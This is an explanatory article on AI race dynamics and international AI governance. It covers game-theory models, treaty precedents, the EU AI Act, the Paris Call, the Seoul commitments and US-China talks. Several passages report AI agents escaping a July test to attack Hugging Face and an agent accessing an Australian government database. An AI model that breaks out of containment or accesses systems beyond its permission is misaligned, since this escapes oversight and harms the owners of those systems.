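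Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, and a person can consistently oppose state laws while wanting a strict federal one. OpenAI's blueprint would have copied state rules into federal law. But federal preemption, in which federal law blocks or replaces state laws, leaves the public with fewer protections if Congress blocks state laws before passing anything as strict. Anthropic's June framework also called for preemption, but only for the safety functions that a federal law would cover.

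### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic has asked for more legislation than its main rivals have, yet a public statement on 18 November called it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

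The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. People with such different views are unlikely to have had the same remedy in mind, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular rule. The point about February is more damaging, because it shows that Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary safety commitment when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

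Amodei's November essay gives Anthropic's general defence of staying in the race, although he may not have written it as a reply. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

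Anthropic alone would judge whether it had reached that point, while under pressure from its investors and spending commitments to carry on. The legislation Amodei has outlined would at least bring outside auditors and evaluators into the decision.

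## Why might one country's rules not be enough?

Fitzpatrick's claim that no country can make AI safe alone describes a collective-action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In overfishing, for example, a crew that holds back leaves more fish for the others, so no crew holds back and the stock collapses. In Fitzpatrick's version, a country that slows its AI companies bears the whole burden, shares the added safety with the rest of the world, and may lose its lead to a rival.

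Three days after the interview, a Newsweek opinion piece, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026), made much the same case. It argued that American guardrails would be "symbolic at best" if China, Europe and others followed different rules or none. That may be true of only some rules, depending on how much a rule slows AI development and how much danger one careful country can remove by itself.

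### A game for two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other will choose. The winner gets a large benefit, and the loser gets a smaller one because it can still adopt the technology later. If either country chooses the faster pace, both suffer a harm that represents accidents, misuse and conflict.

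Abraham and colleagues give formulas, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and the shared harm lowers each country's payoff by 1. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a careful country has only a 25% chance against a racing one. If both hold back, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If both race, their chances are still equal, but the harm reduces each country's expected payoff to 5. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

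| Shared harm of 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 5, although both would prefer the 6 they could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reasoned along these lines in October 2025, after a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. It argued that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

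If racing risks a disaster and the shared harm rises from 1 to 3, the payoff for mutual restraint stays the same and every other payoff falls by 2.

| Shared harm of 3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, getting 6 instead of 5. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, getting 3 instead of 1. This is an assurance game, in which each country restrains itself if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, each country must think the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If the harm rises to 5, a likelihood above 40% is enough. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes the real relationship in similar terms, with restraint making sense only if each side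 is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

In this model, a country whose rival is racing always does better by racing too, however large the harm. One racing country is enough to cause the full harm, so a second adds no danger and improves its own chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which both sides race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out when each side compares its options. This is hard to accept as a description of AI, since two reckless projects are presumably more dangerous than one. A government that believed this would have some reason to hold back even if its rival did not.

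Real governments can also change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues add a version of the game with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then countries earn money from ordinary AI. With a harm of 1, as in the first table, and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country will stay careful if doing so earns it at least about 0.11 more per round than racing would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless fear of the harm grows as well.

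### Rivalry and information

The countries in that example can choose between only two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, lets each competitor decide how much safety to give up.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability, then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity towards one another. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

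Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams, assuming that abandoning all safety helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Chance of disaster | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's ability | 50% | 0% |
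| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 67% | 42% |

Risk is lower in every row of the table when teams are less hostile to each other, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to gamble. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the table rises to 80%.

The race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to do the same to stay ahead. But more information doesn't always add risk. At the lower enmity, two teams that know both teams' abilities run less risk than two that each know only their own.

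A team in this model chooses its level of safety once. It can't respond to what a rival does afterwards, so it can't make a deal with the rival or punish it for cheating. The model therefore doesn't show that the United States and China should hide their progress from each other.

### Newer models

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace, meaning that a leader eventually stops to wait for safety research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy does harm.

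Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Suppose safety research moves at half a firm's top speed and rivals learn of each other's progress six months late. A firm that cheats can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), deals with trust more directly. In its model, each firm can stop for good, but neither is sure that the other is rational enough ever to do so. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never, and with high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped eventually helps, but a small improvement can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof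 that the other has stopped than stop first, and better monitoring makes waiting more attractive.

It also matters who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues model two states that either race or pause, and assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. In one case, the two states are equally matched, are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, and would get nothing from losing. By the paper's formulas, both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. A government that took human extinction seriously would put the ratio far above 8.9, while one that agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical essay might see little reason to pause.

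When one state has a clear lead, the two sides stop racing at different costs. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace. It would pause once the cost passed about 1.4, even if its rival kept racing. The laggard would race against a paused leader until the cost passed about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the opening to catch up. One country's rules would do least to stop the race in this range, and a treaty would have to offer the laggard something in return for stopping.

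Some researchers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong description of the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that any AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous, by raising the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. That would make the race a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes the other side more likely to race. A government that treats its rival's speed as fixed therefore overestimates what it gains by speeding up.

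Part of the problem may not need a treaty. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power each lab may use to make models more capable would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. More importantly, a single lab's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down.

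Congress could impose such a rule on American labs by itself, so how much a treaty would add depends on how far behind foreign developers are. American law alone could allow about as much time for caution as the length of that lead, whether it is months or years.

### Is AI like climate change?

Fitzpatrick's comparison of AI with climate change works in two respects. In both cases, the harm crosses borders, and restraint costs the country that practises it. A power company that closes a coal plant early and a lab that delays a model both give up income, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

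The harm builds up differently, though. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the same total, so a country that cuts its emissions by a tenth helps by that much, whatever others do. With AI, a single careless developer might cause a disaster that everyone else had worked to avoid, so it is more important for an AI agreement to include every capable country. But there are far fewer countries to include, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, while nearly every country burns fossil fuels.

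Environmental treaties have a mixed record. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs that DuPont supported, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were feasible. American officials had estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so.

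The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries, but not for developing countries such as China and India. Months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011 without paying a penalty. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, yet global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

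The difference between the treaties fits the worked example. Montreal's trade ban made it less profitable to race while others held back, and its payments made it more attractive to join. Once most countries had joined, the rest had good reason to follow. Kyoto did little to change the payoffs and left out countries whose emissions were growing fastest.

AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two states by citing the "immense concentration" of computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would require. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Countries that control this supply could withhold chips from those that refuse to join an agreement, much as Montreal's members withheld CFCs. But Washington already restricts chip sales to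 China, so it can't use those restrictions as a new threat. It would probably have to offer China some access as a reward, and that offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

AI is harder in other ways. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical, but a lab has no harmless substitute for a more capable model. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, while Fauchet expects any AI standard to need revisiting within a year or two. Military value is probably the biggest obstacle, because a government may believe that better AI would win it a war, whereas emitting more carbon dioxide makes no army stronger. In the worked example, that belief widens the gap between winning and losing, which pushes the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma.

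The ozone treaty is therefore a better guide than climate change to how an AI agreement could hold together, and arms control probably better explains why governments might refuse one.

### The case for national rules

Critics of Fitzpatrick's argument can point out that national laws often reach foreign companies, because any company that wants a country's customers has to follow its rules. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An American or Chinese developer has to comply or give up about 450 million potential customers.

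The Act also covers frontier models. It places stricter duties on developers of models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is above 10^25. Since August 2025, these developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

Other parts of the timetable have slipped. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates:

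- 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content in a form that machines can read.
- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Despite the delay, the amendments kept the law's basic risk-based approach, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. They also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

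But market access gives a government power mainly over what companies sell in its market. A Shanghai lab with no European customers could run a test like OpenAI's in July without breaking the AI Act, which also exempts military uses. Rules can be hard to enforce even on a product that Europeans use. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek said European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the company's open-weight models from elsewhere. That case arose under privacy law, but anyone enforcing AI rules would face the same difficulty.

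Another objection is that a leading country can set standards that others copy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" after the EU's influence. Companies often apply the strictest major standard everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, and governments borrow existing laws. Brazil modelled much of its 2018 data protection law on the EU's, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has stricter rules for riskier uses, like the EU's. The United States might have even more influence over AI because so many frontier developers are American.

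However, countries are most likely to copy a rule when it costs little to follow or opens a market. A limit on the speed of AI development does neither, and rivals gain most by not copying it. China also needs a foreign template less than Fitzpatrick's argument might suggest. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China has already built an extensive framework for regulating AI risks. Many of the Chinese rules cover services open to the public and the content they produce, so they may do little about a dangerous model inside a lab. Still, they show that China is willing to restrict its own companies without a treaty.

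Fitzpatrick should worry most about the objection that waiting for a treaty can excuse doing nothing at home. When the Senate voted before Kyoto, it was reasonable to want China to make commitments too, but the demand also gave senators a respectable reason to oppose costly measures in their own country. An AI company that dislikes a bill can likewise say that it supports rules, as long as they are global.

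Supporters of a treaty can reply that a country can adopt its own rules and still seek a treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and the prospect of further American rules helped win DuPont's support for a treaty.

Whether a country waits for others before adopting a rule should depend on how much the rule slows its AI development. In the first table, where shared harm is low at 1, a careful country has a 25% chance against a racing rival. If its rules barely slowed it down, so that it had a 45% chance instead, racing against a careful country would yield 5.4, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. A country that was careful alone would give up only 0.4, compared with 2 before. Monitoring agents during tests, reporting incidents and warning possible victims probably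 slow development this little, and some American states already require a few such measures. A strict limit on development speed would set a country back much more if rivals ignored it. A government could pass the less restrictive rules at once and write the speed limit into law so that it takes effect only when the other countries with frontier developers adopt one too.

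## What international rules on AI already exist?

No treaty in force limits how companies build or test frontier models, so Fitzpatrick is right that international guardrails are missing where he most wants them. Governments have signed many documents about AI, some of which have some legal force. But apart from the EU's AI Act, which covers the bloc's 27 members, the ones about frontier models have no legal force. The table lists the main documents, roughly in order of how close they are to being law.

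| Instrument | United States | China | Binding? | On frontier models? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Signed only | Not in it | Once in force | Only indirectly | First report within two years of joining |
| Talks on autonomous weapons (2026) | Taking part | Taking part | Undecided | No | Draft text within two years |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | No | Yes, as advice | Yearly report and meeting |
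| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Barely | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Most leading developers | Three developers | No | Yes | February 2025 |

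None of them gives an international body the power to fine a company or block a model.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. eucrim, a European law journal, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Twenty countries and the EU have signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

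Signatories must ratify the convention to be bound by its rules, and only the EU has done so, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

Countries that join must make sure AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider banning uses they judge incompatible with those values. They report their progress to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but can't punish anyone.

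Under the text that the Council of the EU published, these duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country must "address risks" but can choose how. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. If the United States ratified the convention, it could make the same choice as Ukraine, and little might change for OpenAI.

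The convention also has large exceptions. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. SecurityWeek objected that when tensions are high, a government can describe almost anything as national security. According to the Commission proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A test like OpenAI's in July, during which the break-in happened, could therefore fall outside the convention if the model was unreleased.

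The convention's origins explain much of its scope. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way it covers public bodies and companies to its negotiation within the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. Negotiations started in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, when the familiar worries were biased welfare algorithms and facial recognition. According to news reports during the talks, the United States also pressed to keep private companies out. Military and research exemptions made it easier for governments to sign, but they exclude much of the work that countries would be racing to do.

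Even the one ratification may change little, because the EU declared that it would meet the convention's obligations regarding companies through its AI Act, which European developers had to follow anyway.

Older treaties cover a little of what the convention omits. In September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members, including the United States and China, to develop such weapons by any means, and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. But it has no inspectors and sets no testing standard for a company whose model might help a terrorist.

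### Autonomous weapons

Military AI may get its own rules sooner. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussions, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

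The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. Three days after the Geneva decision, he was still asking governments to launch the negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

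Even a strict treaty on these weapons would not have covered the July break-in, which involved no weapon and no army. Such a treaty is relevant to Fitzpatrick's argument mainly as a warning about how long international agreements can take.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every country, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

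The General Assembly created both by consensus, but by February 2026 the United States opposed the panel. It called the panel an overreach and voted against the list of members, which passed by 117 votes to 2 with China in favour.

The panel has at least taken up frontier AI quickly. In September it published an account of how OpenAI's agents got out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Security Council on 23 September that countries need a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report them.

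That was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, this case involved an American company's agent getting into a foreign government's system.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every country without a treaty. It did so in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and at the September meeting they disagreed about the UN's role. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite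 position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In 2025, China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Declarations about frontier AI began with the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little beyond working together to understand the risks.

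Later summits moved away from that subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration from New Delhi. It dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, with safety a minor theme, and created no duties.

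The summits left some working institutions. Around the time of Bletchley, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government team that tests models. In November 2024, ten governments formed a network of such bodies. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model, which any common standard would need. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

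China is not a member, and the network can't require anyone to hand over a model. Its members rely on national law or a company's consent to get access to models.

### Two calls from the autumn of 2026

Governments returned to frontier risks after the July break-in. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (full text: President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Norway, Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes certain levels of ability.

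That institution is the most ambitious proposal in these documents, but the leaders only asked others to explore it. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed such calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

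President Emmanuel Macron's office published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were the first countries to sign. The list remained open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and the version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face also signed, but Google and Meta did not. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US government did not sign.

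The signatories made several promises that fit the July break-in closely:

- Developers will have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
- Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks.
- Those who evaluate models will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in a shared public repository.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

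Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Fitzpatrick's September letter also requested incident reporting, but the signatories merely recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing information about serious ones and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in a country without such standards.

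The Paris Call sets no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked means of enforcement. A company that ignored it would risk only some embarrassment, and Google and Meta do not face that risk.

These documents create no legal duties, for practical reasons. A company can't join an ordinary treaty, but its chief executive can sign a declaration alongside a head of state. Parliaments also don't have to ratify a declaration, so leaders can agree on one within weeks of an incident. And governments still have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so it is hard to write a duty that a court could apply.

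### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

On 23 November, six days before Fitzpatrick's interview, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He made the request in Bridgetown, Barbados, at the close of a special summit on AI safety. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

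Guterres did not specify a treaty. In September he had said that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That suggests he wants something firmer than another declaration. But a Secretary-General can only ask, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to handle the deadline.

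Governments have different priorities. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants at the summit had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but she also said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms. The Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's final document, asks for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. A country with no frontier developer may care more about access to AI than about limits on others' models, and it would have little reason to join a framework that offered only limits.

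Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Washington had already stated its view of global governance in September, though it has been willing to discuss AI incidents directly with Beijing.

A year is very short for a broad agreement. The Council of Europe's convention took about two years to negotiate and is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. Narrow treaties can take much less time. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force in October. Its members, including the United States and China, must warn other countries about accidents that could spread radiation across borders.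 A similar duty to report AI incidents might be possible within Guterres's year, but a testing regime with independent oversight almost certainly is not.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the best test of whether voluntary promises work, because they set a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

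METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. The other eight signatories included Mistral and all three of the Chinese companies. The frameworks varied widely. xAI met the deadline with a draft about future systems and published a finished version in August.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual safety documentation, which it began to publish some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and there was no body to settle the dispute.

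The promise not to build a model that a company cannot make safe has been weakened the most. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Both companies can argue that they still manage severe risks in other ways, but much less of the original promise remains. The changes support Fitzpatrick's argument about competition, since each company loosened a promise that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals carried on.

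An earlier set of promises had a similar record. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on their voluntary 2023 commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Still, rivals can't rely on a company's promise if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

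### Do promises turn into laws?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as early versions of later laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which made a large part of the Seoul promise compulsory within sixteen months. The AI convention's definition of an AI system also closely follows the one in the nonbinding AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

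International agreements often start without specific limits and add them later. In 1985 governments signed an ozone convention that didn't require cuts in CFCs, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol to require them. A convention like this gives governments a place to meet and shared evidence to debate. The UN's scientific panel and the institutes' network could do the same for AI.

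Sceptics think that promises can take the place of laws. AI executives signed an accord with Trump in September 2026, while he was rejecting calls for more oversight, and it is mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government with signatures from the leading companies can say that it has acted, and the companies can tell legislators that a statute is unnecessary.

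American experience since 2023 supports both views. Three months after the first companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, so a voluntary scheme did lead to a legal duty. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and state legislatures then did more than the federal government to write the commitments into law.

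The evidence suggests that commitments lead to law when they are specific enough to copy and a legislature wants to copy them. The Seoul promise specified a document and a date, so METR could count who had complied and California could write the requirement into a statute. Most of the Paris Call is less specific, which leaves legislators less to copy. Its signatories could improve it without a treaty by setting a date for the public repository of test results and agreeing on what counts as a serious incident.

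## Can the United States and China agree on AI safeguards?

The United States and China have agreed on a few AI safeguards in outline. By early December 2026 they had announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI risks. American officials also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these measures sets rules for AI companies, so they cover only part of what Fitzpatrick wanted.

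### The 2026 talks

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had talked about guardrails, according to Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The two leaders agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these talks as the first AI dialogue with China under the Trump administration.

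Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Each country would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The American side refused to discuss US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese officials called the talks "not bad" but did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

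Trump sounded much less interested. On the morning of his 24 September meeting with Xi, he wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China's position was the same. His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", including today's models.

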